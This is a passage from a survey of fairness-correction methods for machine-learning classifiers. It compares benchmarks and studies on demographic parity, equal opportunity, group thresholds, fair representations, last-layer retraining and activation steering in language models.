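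The equation also roughly predicts the sizes of the gaps between groups. On Adult, the reductions approach with equalised odds had an overall true positive rate of 49% and a false positive rate of about 7%. If those rates were the same for both sexes, the rates of positive predictions would be about 12% for women and 21% for men, a ratio of 0.57, compared with a measured ratio of 0.58.

When the same algorithm enforced demographic parity, it left a 29-point gap in true positive rates. Women must have had the higher rate, because a higher rate for men would have added to their base-rate advantage and kept the positive rates far apart. Since few people in Adult have positive labels, women's 29-point lead offset only about 6 points of the gap in positive rates, and their 3-point lead in false positive rates offset about 2 more. Together these nearly cancelled the 10 points that came from base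 rates. Islam and colleagues note that many corrections reverse the direction of discrimination and call these effects generally small, but this reversed gap was three times the size of the original.

Three other methods, all pre-processing, brought predictions on the Adult dataset closer to demographic parity and also narrowed the gap in true positive rates, but these results need a different explanation. Two of the methods, reweighing and the disparate impact remover (which edits features so that each has a similar distribution in both groups), lowered the overall true positive rate from 56% to 21%. When a model finds so few high earners of either sex, the rates for men and women have less room to differ. The third method, which alters both features and labels, had an accuracy of 75%, about what a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

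Enforcing equal opportunity moved a model away from demographic parity in only one result, on COMPAS, and that result may be a reporting error. The ratio of positive rates fell from 0.57 to 0.53, although the gaps in true and false positive rates both narrowed. The reported gaps imply a ratio of about 0.8. Even for the uncorrected model, the other reported rates imply a ratio of 0.69 rather than 0.57, so the COMPAS ratios are more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size.

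### How often corrections improve each measure

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods on eight tasks from five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank's marketing records and a medical survey. They combined the methods with seven kinds of model and repeated each combination 50 times. The table shows the share of combinations in which a method significantly reduced each gap.

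| Gap between groups | Share significantly reduced |
|---|---|
| Positive rates | 59% |
| True positive rates | 52% |
| Average of true and false positive rate gaps | 50% |
| Error rates | 24% |

The average is 46%. These figures pool all the methods, whatever their target, so they don't show how often enforcing one criterion helped another.

One of the methods, reject option classification, does allow that comparison, because Chen and colleagues ran it with three different targets. It changes decisions that the model was unsure about, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other. The table gives each version's average rank among the 17 methods across all tasks and models, where 1 is best.

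| Target | Average rank on positive rates | Average rank on true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rates | 4 | 8 |
| True and false positive rates | 10 | 6 |
| True positive rates | 11 | 7 |

Switching the target from true positive rates to positive rates improved the average rank on positive rates by seven places and worsened the average rank on true positive rates by only one. This seems to favour demographic parity as a target, but the ranks are averaged over tasks with different base rates, and they don't show how large a gap is or which group is ahead. A version that widened the gap on Adult and narrowed it on COMPAS could still get a middle rank.

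Learned fair representations, a method meant to encode each person without revealing their group, had the best average rank of all the methods on both positive rates (2) and true positive rates (3), although it is designed for demographic parity. It also significantly reduced predictive performance, with a large effect, in 89% of the cases that Chen and colleagues examined.

A later benchmark may explain why learned fair representations did so well on both criteria. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) introduced FairPrep, a framework for testing methods that correct the training data, and found that this method greatly changed the labels. The share of positive labels fell from 24% to 10% on Adult and from 53% to 3% on COMPAS, and rose from 70% to 100% on German Credit. A model trained on data in which everyone has a positive label will accept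 everyone, which closes both gaps. FairPrep and the 2022 comparison both build on AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit, so the changed labels probably explain at least part of the method's high ranks.

FairPrep's main results come from measuring the data before any model is trained, which can be misleading. The disparate impact remover edits features but not labels, and the group-fairness measures compare only labels, so they showed no effect on Adult. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that the remover has limited impact on its own. But when Islam and colleagues trained a model on the edited data, the ratio of positive rates rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

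Oldfield and colleagues also report one set of results from trained models, for reweighing on Adult with logistic regression. As they varied the decision threshold from 0.01 to 0.99, reweighing kept most fairness measures closer to parity with similar balanced accuracy, but the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates still fluctuated. On Adult, the effect of reweighing on criteria it does not target therefore depends partly on the threshold.

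### Methods that cannot aim at true positive rates

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods on six datasets and measured seven criteria. Its main results come from predicting who has public health insurance, using census records of 1.1 million people. Only some of the methods can directly target equal true positive rates.

They report that two of the others, Prejudice Remover and LAFTR, still did well on equal opportunity, and suggest that these methods correct bias at a "deeper" level. During training, Prejudice Remover penalizes predictions that depend on group membership. LAFTR uses adversarial removal.

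Only Prejudice Remover is a clear case of spillover from demographic parity, because LAFTR can take labels into account. The benchmark's overview lists the sum of the true positive and true negative rates among LAFTR's possible targets. Prejudice Remover also lost less performance. Under limits on the equal opportunity violation across groups defined by sex, age and race, its AUROC was 79.2%, compared with 81.2% for the uncorrected model and between 70.7% and 74.6% for LAFTR.

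The benchmark also measures something slightly different from the effect of enforcing one criterion on the other. For each criterion and limit, Defrance and colleagues chose the best-performing correction strength among those that met the limit, so the strength chosen for demographic parity may differ from the one chosen for equal opportunity. The results therefore show that some setting of Prejudice Remover can reduce the equal opportunity violation, but not what happens to equal opportunity in a model tuned for demographic parity.

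These results also use predicted scores instead of the decisions the criteria normally use, and this choice greatly changed how the methods ranked. A method that sets a separate threshold for each group performed very well on decisions and poorly on scores.

### Which groups' rates change

Most comparisons report only the size of a gap, so they can't show which group's rate moved or whether the gap reversed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report rates for each group in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. They applied eight methods to 44 tasks, using four kinds of model and the same five datasets as the 2022 study. In 32 of the tasks, they compared two groups defined by one attribute.

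Across the 256 combinations of method and two-group task, the disadvantaged group's positive rate rose significantly in 164 and its true positive rate did so in 142. The advantaged group's positive rate fell significantly in 133 and its true positive rate did so in 130. Changes in the opposite direction were rare. A correction therefore usually moves both rates in the same direction within a group, as moving a threshold does.

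The next table shows the average gaps, calculated from each group's average rates, before and after four of the corrections. A positive gap means the advantaged group has the higher rate.

| Method | Gap in positive rates | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +14.1 | +9.9 | +10.5 |
| Adversarial debiasing | +10.8 | +0.5 | +9.9 |
| Reweighing | +6.1 | −1.5 | +2.4 |
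| Equalised odds post-processing | +7.3 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| FairSMOTE | +6.5 | −1.8 | +2.0 |

FairSMOTE creates artificial training examples so that every combination of group and label is equally common, and removes examples whose labels seem biased. Like reweighing, it nearly closed the average gaps in true and false positive rates but left the positive rates more than 6 points apart. The rate equation predicts this result when base rates differ.

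The averages can hide large gaps in individual tasks. An average gap of 0.5 points could come from a 10-point gap in one task and a 9-point gap in the opposite direction in another. Adversarial debiasing raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate in 16 tasks, by up to 22.6 points, and lowered it in four.

Chen and colleagues describe the pattern as zero-sum, because the disadvantaged group gains while the advantaged group loses. They contrast it with earlier studies of images and text, in which corrections made both groups worse off. They also tried applying one recent method, MirrorFair, only to the disadvantaged group. This improved that group's outcomes without lowering the other group's. Compared with applying the method to everyone, accuracy was similar and the overall positive rate was on average just 1 point higher. The approach requires the developer to use group membership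 when making decisions, and it works only where extra positive decisions are possible.

### What correlations between measures can predict

If two gaps usually rise and fall together, a developer might hope to correct both by enforcing one criterion. Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) propose a way to identify such pairs. They divide the training data by group and label, sample from it repeatedly to produce many different classifiers, and discard those whose accuracy is too low. They calculate 16 fairness measures for each remaining classifier, and the correlation between every pair of measures. They repeat this 30 times, average the correlations, and choose a few measures to represent the rest.

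They claim that reducing a representative measure approximately reduces the measures it represents, but they warn in a footnote that the correlations are not causation. Even if two gaps are perfectly correlated, a correction can make them diverge.

Suppose that in every model, the gap in true positive rates equals the gap in false positive rates, and base rates add 10 points to the gap in positive rates. Models with gaps of 2, 8 and 15 points in true positive rates then have gaps of 12, 18 and 25 points in positive rates, so the two gaps have a correlation of 1. Enforcing demographic parity on the middle model reduces its gap in positive rates from 18 points to zero, but changes its gap in true positive rates from 8 points in one group's favour to 10 points in the other's.

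The correlation is an unreliable guide here because it describes how the gaps vary together, not where each one reaches zero. It also comes only from models in which the same group has both the higher positive rate and the higher true positive rate. If the sample included models close to demographic parity, the absolute gap in true positive rates would start to rise as the gap in positive rates fell, and the correlation would be weaker.

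The 2022 study by Chen and colleagues provides more relevant evidence, because it correlates the changes that corrections cause. Over all tasks and models, changes in the positive rate gap and the true positive rate gap had a rank correlation of 0.69. But when calculated separately for each combination of task and model, the correlation was significantly positive in only 34 of 56. Each of these calculations uses at most 17 methods, too few to detect a moderate correlation, so the other 22 combinations don't show that the gaps were unrelated.

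The true positive rate gap correlated more strongly, at 0.91, with the average of the true and false positive rate gaps. Part of this correlation arises because the average includes the true positive rate gap. The weaker correlation with positive rates also fits the rate equation, since positive labels are rare in some of these datasets (about 13% in the bank data).

*Software Fairness Dilemma* also finds that changes in the two gaps are positively correlated, but it calculates the changes from absolute values, which don't show whether a gap passed zero and reversed direction.

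### How far the comparisons generalise

The four studies are not fully independent because they share datasets. Both studies led by Chen use the same five, FairPrep uses nearly the same five, and Islam and colleagues use three of them. One of the five, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census. A result that appears in all four studies may therefore reflect the base rates of a few old datasets.

Some of these datasets are also small. German Credit has 1,000 people, so a 30% test set has about 300. If 90 are women, about 58 women have positive labels, and the standard error of the gap in true positive rates is about 5 points. The uncorrected gap in Islam and colleagues' table was 6 points, and two of the equalised odds corrections raised it to 8. Given that error, neither increase is clear evidence of harm. Narla's threshold corrections were unreliable in small groups for the same reason.

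Islam and colleagues retrained each method on ten random splits of Adult and found that results were generally stable, but slightly less so for measures that a method did not target. When they added errors to the COMPAS training data, methods that aim at demographic parity usually stayed within 5% of their earlier score on that criterion, while methods that aim at equal error rates lost 8% to 20% on theirs. The effects on untargeted measures were again unpredictable.

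Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2024) argues that a benchmark with one fixed setup can favour some methods by accident, because fairness scores vary with random seeds, feature selection and training settings. It found that most of the methods it tested performed similarly once tuned. An apparent difference between two methods in their effect on the other criterion may therefore come from how strongly each one enforced its own.

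The labels are another source of uncertainty. Defrance and colleagues included a dataset of 856 school students with two sets of labels, one from people who guessed whether each student would succeed and one from the students' actual results. Among models trained on the guesses, fairer ones were less accurate when tested against the guesses but more accurate when tested against the actual results. Most benchmarks have only one set of labels, so researchers can't use them to check whether a gap in true positive rates comes from the model or from the labels.

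None of these comparisons varies base rates while holding everything else constant, as Parikh and colleagues did. *FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026), a recent healthcare benchmark, comes closer. It tests 12 methods with six kinds of model on seven datasets and measures 11 fairness criteria, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. It sorts the datasets by whether the labels, the groups and the combinations of the two are balanced or skewed, and ranks the methods separately for each category. Unequal base rates are one cause of skewed combinations, so the results for each category are more informative about spillover than an average over all datasets.

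Criscuolo and colleagues count 69,696 experimental configurations, many more than earlier studies. But the benchmark has 792 different combinations of model, method and task, where a task is one of 11 pairs of dataset and protected attribute. They count each combination once for every choice of fairness measure, performance measure and one of two ways of comparing results. The ranking also treats each fairness measure separately. To measure spillover, a researcher would have to take methods that enforce one criterion and compare both signed gaps before and after the correction, within datasets that have similar base rates.

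## Whether to correct the representation, the final layer or the decision

A developer with a biased neural network can change its training data, its representation, its final layer or the thresholds that turn its scores into decisions. A correction at any of these points can target either demographic parity or equal opportunity, but corrections at different points require different information, and different later changes can undo them.

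| Place | Labels and group information needed | What can undo the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Group membership in the training data, plus reliable labels for equal opportunity | Training, because balanced data don't guarantee balanced decisions |
| Representation | The same | A change in the population, or a final layer that uses group information the removal missed |
| Final layer | Group membership and labels in the training data; the labels must be reliable for equal opportunity | A change to the encoder or the threshold |
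| Decision | Group membership for past cases and usually for each new one, plus reliable past labels for equal opportunity | A model update that changes the scores, or a new threshold |

Only a correction to the representation could survive every later step, and only if the representation is exactly invariant and the population stays the same. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the designer of a representation needs data from the population in which others will use it.

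### Whether fair representations give fair decisions

Many researchers remove group information from representations because they expect the decisions to become fairer. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this expectation in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* They used the same two tasks as in their separate work on training losses, predicting the mood of tweets and the occupations in biographies.

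For each method, they trained a probe to predict a person's group from the final representation and called the probe's accuracy leakage. They compared leakage with the gap, measured as in their other study. For the tweets, this measure is of equalised odds.

The gated model receives each person's group as an input, instead of removing that information, and learns from balanced data. The two contrastive methods train the encoder to give people with the same label similar representations while mixing the groups. One mixes the groups across everyone, to target demographic parity, and the other mixes them only among people with the same label, to target equal opportunity for every label. Gaps are in percentage points.

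| Method | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: gap | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| Null-space projection | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| FairBatch | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Penalty on loss differences | 85.7% | 9.9 | 97.2% | 11.6 |
| Gated model | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
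| Contrastive, across everyone | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
| Contrastive, within each label | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |

The gated model has some of the smallest gaps even though its representation reveals everyone's group, so removing group information was not necessary for a small gap. Removing part of it was not sufficient either, since the contrastive methods reduced leakage the most on the biographies but barely changed the gap.

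Shen and colleagues also report correlations between the two kinds of fairness of 0.07 for the tweets and −0.22 for the biographies. They calculated these from thousands of points simulated from five runs of each method. Simulated points add no information about other methods, so the correlations are less certain than the number of points suggests. The gated model is better evidence, because a single counterexample disproves the claim that small gaps require low leakage.

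Leakage is a poor guide here, partly because a final layer can ignore group information or use it to correct a bias. Leakage is also closer to a measure of demographic parity than of equal opportunity. If no classifier could identify the group from the tweets with more than 54.2% accuracy, the gap in positive rates could be at most 8.4 points, but the gap in true positive rates could be much larger.

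The test tweets have equal base rates, so class-conditional invariance would have reduced leakage to 50%, but the method meant to achieve it left leakage at 80.1%. The results therefore don't show that complete removal within each label would fail. Parikh and colleagues removed more of the group information and found that class-conditional invariance usually reduced the equalised-odds gap.

Studies of pretrained language models also find a weak link between internal bias and later decisions. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compares bias measures for 19 models and finds that bias in the representations does not necessarily correlate with bias in applications. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) shows that a model's associations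 between groups and value-laden words can be independent of how fairly it performs.

### Networks that learn group membership to reach demographic parity

Training for demographic parity can increase the information about group membership in a representation. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on the CelebA photographs with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average scores. They used twelve penalty strengths for each of 72 pairs of a target and a protected attribute, such as smiling and being young. They then trained a linear classifier to recover the protected attribute from each network's last representation.

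In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62 of them. When the network predicted whether a person was attractive, the classifier's accuracy at recovering sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

To find out how the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two final layers, or heads. One head computes a score f for the target, and the other computes an estimate g of the person's group, close to 0 or 1. The combined network gives a positive decision when:

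f + a₁g + a₂ > 0

If g is exactly 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the thresholds for f are −a₂ and −a₂ − a₁. The network therefore applies a separate threshold to each group, based on its own prediction of group membership. Both heads are linear functions of the same representation, so they can merge into one ordinary final layer, and someone who looked only at the network's architecture would not see the two thresholds.

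With suitable a₁ and a₂, this network matched the penalised network's decisions about as closely as a penalised network retrained with a new random seed. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's inferred group with a typical value for the other group. In the fairest models for predicting attractiveness, this changed about 30% of decisions, whereas retraining alone changed about 7%. The figure reached 35% for a method that changes training labels instead of adding a penalty. The replacement changed few decisions where the correction had barely reduced the gap in positive rates.

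These networks behave as if they had explicit group thresholds, which may be illegal. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the US employment discrimination law, bans different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in employment tests, even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. Lohaus and colleagues make the legal argument that inferring the group makes no legal difference and that such training is probably unlawful in many US settings, while EU law gives developers more freedom.

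They tested only demographic parity, and they don't expect the same behaviour from methods that remove group information from the representation. The photographs they used make sex easy to recognise, and a network may infer the group less accurately from tabular data.

Comparing outcomes alone can miss such differences in treatment. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) notes that a model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, leaving the groups' positive rates equal. Ferrara's test measures how much each feature contributed to each decision and checks whether a classifier can predict the group from these contributions. However, the test can flag a model that applies the same rule to everyone, because if the groups' incomes differ, income will contribute differently to their decisions.

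### Retraining only the final layer

If a representation already contains the information needed for good decisions, a developer can keep it and retrain the final layer. Mao, Deng and colleagues tested this in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), using two photograph datasets. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the UTKFace task is to recognise whether someone is over 35. The groups are women and men, and only 1% of the CelebA photographs show blond men.

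They first trained a network without fairness correction, then trained a new final layer on a small sample with equal numbers from each combination of group and label. They also added a penalty for violating equalised odds. The table shows results on new photographs, averaged over 20 runs. The gap is the larger of the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate, in percentage points.

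| What they trained | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: gap | UTKFace: accuracy | UTKFace: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 91.4% | 49.9 | 80.4% | 14.1 |
| Final layer, no correction | 91.3% | 32.7 | 79.3% | 15.2 |
| Final layer, balanced sample | 90.8% | 20.7 | 79.7% | 10.4 |
| Final layer, penalty | 90.1% | 15.3 | 79.3% | 14.0 |
| Final layer, balanced sample and penalty | 89.2% | 10.7 | 78.1% | 2.6 |

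The whole network memorised the labels of the CelebA training photographs. It then had perfect accuracy and no gap between groups, so the penalty had nothing left to correct. The final layer alone has too few parameters to memorise the labels.

The original network's representation already contained the information needed to recognise hair colour. Mao and colleagues made pictures that showed only hair and retrained the final layer on 428 of them. Accuracy for the worst-performing combination of sex and hair colour was then 86%, compared with 27% for the original network on ordinary photographs. The two sets of pictures differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

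The final layer may not be the best part to retrain. Mao and colleagues retrained other blocks of the network on the balanced sample. Retraining any block except the input layer avoided the problem, and retraining an early block typically worked best. The small balanced sample and the limited number of retrained parameters may therefore matter more than the layer's position.

Retraining for equalised odds will not produce demographic parity here, because about 20% of the women and 2% of the men in the CelebA test set are blond. If the corrected model had a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 10% for both sexes, the positive rates for women and men would still differ by 13 points. Mao and colleagues leave out demographic parity because it does not distinguish qualified people from others.

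However, developers can fine-tune a network for either criterion. *FairGrad* (2022) reduced a measure of demographic parity violation from 0.045 to 0.011 on one task, lowering accuracy by 3 points, and a measure of equalised-odds violation from 0.084 to 0.051 on another, lowering accuracy by 4 points. Because the tasks differ, these results don't show how enforcing one criterion affected the other.

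### The case for correcting decisions

Setting a threshold for each group takes less computation than any form of retraining and may work just as well. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that earlier comparisons put thresholds at a disadvantage because researchers often required them to achieve exact equality while allowing other methods a small gap, and applied them to less accurate models.

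Their solution is to "unprocess" each corrected model, which means choosing the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy with no fairness constraint. This shows how good the model's scores are. The comparison then works as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models on each dataset, using 20 combinations of model and fairness method (including no method) with 50 settings each.
2. Unprocess every model and select the most accurate one, ignoring fairness.
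3. Set group thresholds for that model that satisfy equalised odds, first exactly and then with increasingly large permitted gaps.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 evaluations, on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. The fairness methods included learned fair representations and the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues. In every evaluation, adjusting the decision thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat the accuracy of every other method at every permitted gap between groups, within the margin of error. The reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as an uncorrected model.

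Corrections during training can still be useful. In three of the five main datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a method that corrects the data or the training. Those methods produced better scores, and the thresholds then controlled the gap. The results cover only equalised odds and tabular data.

Allowing a small gap also reduces the need for random decisions. In one of their examples, exact equalised odds required randomisation, but allowing a gap of 5 points did not.

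### When thresholds are not enough

Group thresholds normally require an institution to know everyone's group at the time of the decision. The institution may not know it, or the law may forbid using it. Training a model that doesn't take the group as an input solves the first problem but may not solve the second, since the networks Lohaus and colleagues studied inferred the group anyway.

Thresholds also can't recover information that the score has lost. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge theoretical cases in which correcting the decisions is not the best solution, but found none in their data. They suggest this is because the best models' scores were already close to the true probabilities. They did not test images or text.

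Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B have positive labels. A model relies on a feature that predicts the label only in A, where it gives a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. In B the score is unrelated to the label, so any threshold accepts people with positive and negative labels at the same rate. To reach a true positive rate of 80% in B, the developer has to accept 80% of the whole group.

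Suppose the representation also contains a feature that predicts the label equally well in B, and the developer retrains the final layer to use it.

| Correction | True positive rates (A / B) | False positive rates (A / B) | Positive rates (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for B | 80% / 80% | 20% / 80% | 50% / 80% |
| Retrained final layer | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 50% / 32% |

Both corrections satisfy equal opportunity, but the threshold leaves a 30-point gap in positive rates in B's favour and the new final layer leaves an 18-point gap in A's favour. Where the developer makes the correction can therefore change both the size and the direction of the gap in positive rates. If the encoder has discarded the second feature, the developer has to retrain the encoder too.

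### Corrections for language-model classifiers

*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) compares prompting, training and post-processing for classifiers that detect toxic comments. It defines "equal opportunity" as equal false positive rates, as Prost and colleagues do, because "toxic" is the positive label.

The researchers used PaLM 2, a Google language model that is now several generations old. They classified comments as toxic or harmless in two ways, by asking the model directly and by training a logistic regression on its last representation. When asked directly, the model flagged harmless comments in the Muslim group 1.89 times as often as those in the Christian group, and harmless comments in the Jewish group 1.48 times as often. With the logistic regression, the ratios were 2.24 and 1.71.

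They tried three kinds of correction:

- Prompting added a request to be fair in general, to religious groups or to one particular group.
- In-processing added a training penalty on differences between the groups' scores for harmless comments.
- Post-processing trained a small second model with a similar penalty and added its output to the original model's.

Prompting worked least well, leaving false positive rates for the Muslim and Jewish groups about 40% above the Christian group's. In-processing generally gave the best balance of fairness and performance, but it requires training, so it can't correct a model that the developer only prompts. Post-processing also reduced the gap without much loss of performance. A correction trained on a small version of PaLM 2 also helped a larger one, though with a greater loss of performance.

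This kind of post-processing needs group membership and true labels for training, but not group membership for each new comment, so it avoids one of the main drawbacks of group thresholds. The poor results for prompting came from simple requests that gave the model no information about its error rates. Cherepanova and colleagues had more success with demographic parity when they repeatedly rewrote the prompt using measured positive rates.

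### Editing demographic directions inside a model

A newer approach changes a language model's internal vectors while it runs, without retraining it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used it to correct bias in hiring decisions. They gave models résumés that differed only in names suggesting race and sex. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests, but when the prompt included realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of black and female candidates.

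To correct this, they took made-up examples with known race and sex and calculated the average internal vector for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. They then changed every internal vector v to:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the vector's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every vector's position to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. It reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

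Neither the correction nor the measurement used true labels. The measurement compares positive rates between groups with identical qualifications, so it tests demographic parity in an artificial population. If both versions of every résumé receive the same decision, equal opportunity also holds in that population, whatever the labels are. Equal average rates are weaker evidence of equal opportunity, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Real groups of applicants may differ in their qualifications, so the edited model could still have a gap in positive rates or true positive rates between them.

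Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) show in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* why fair decisions may not last. They gave Gemma 3, an open Google model, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with black or white applicants. Approval rates did not depend on the name, but the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two applications grew through the layers. Adding 5 to 40 times this difference to the middle layers reversed nearly all decisions in one direction, though such a large intervention does not represent ordinary use. However, fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters made the model consistently biased, so a later developer could undo its fair behaviour with a small change.

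*DSO* (2025) optimises its edits directly to reduce associations between gender and occupation in generative models, changing less than 0.005% of parameters. It can work with any behaviour that a classifier can identify, so a developer with reliable labels might be able to adapt it to equal opportunity. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, edit a model for tabular data so that its prediction for a person stays the same if the person's group changes. The method compares two versions of one person, so it does not guarantee equal rates between real groups.

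### Matching the correction to the criterion and the data

The table below assumes that the law allows the developer to use the group information listed.

| Criterion wanted | Data available | Where to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Group membership for past and new cases, without reliable labels | Decision thresholds |
| Demographic parity | Group membership and recorded labels for past cases only | Training or the final layer, with a check on whether the model infers the group |
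| Demographic parity for classifiers that others will build | Group membership for a sample of the population in which they will use them | Representation, tested with newly trained probes |
| Equal opportunity | Reliable labels for past cases, and group membership for past and new cases | Thresholds on the most accurate score |
| Equal opportunity | Reliable labels and group membership for past cases only | Final layer, or the encoder if the representation lacks the necessary information |
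| Equal opportunity | Labels missing for rejected people, or biased against a group | Nowhere until the developer has better labels or a sound way to estimate them |
| Same decision for otherwise identical applicants | Pairs of examples that differ only in signs of group membership | Demographic directions inside the model |
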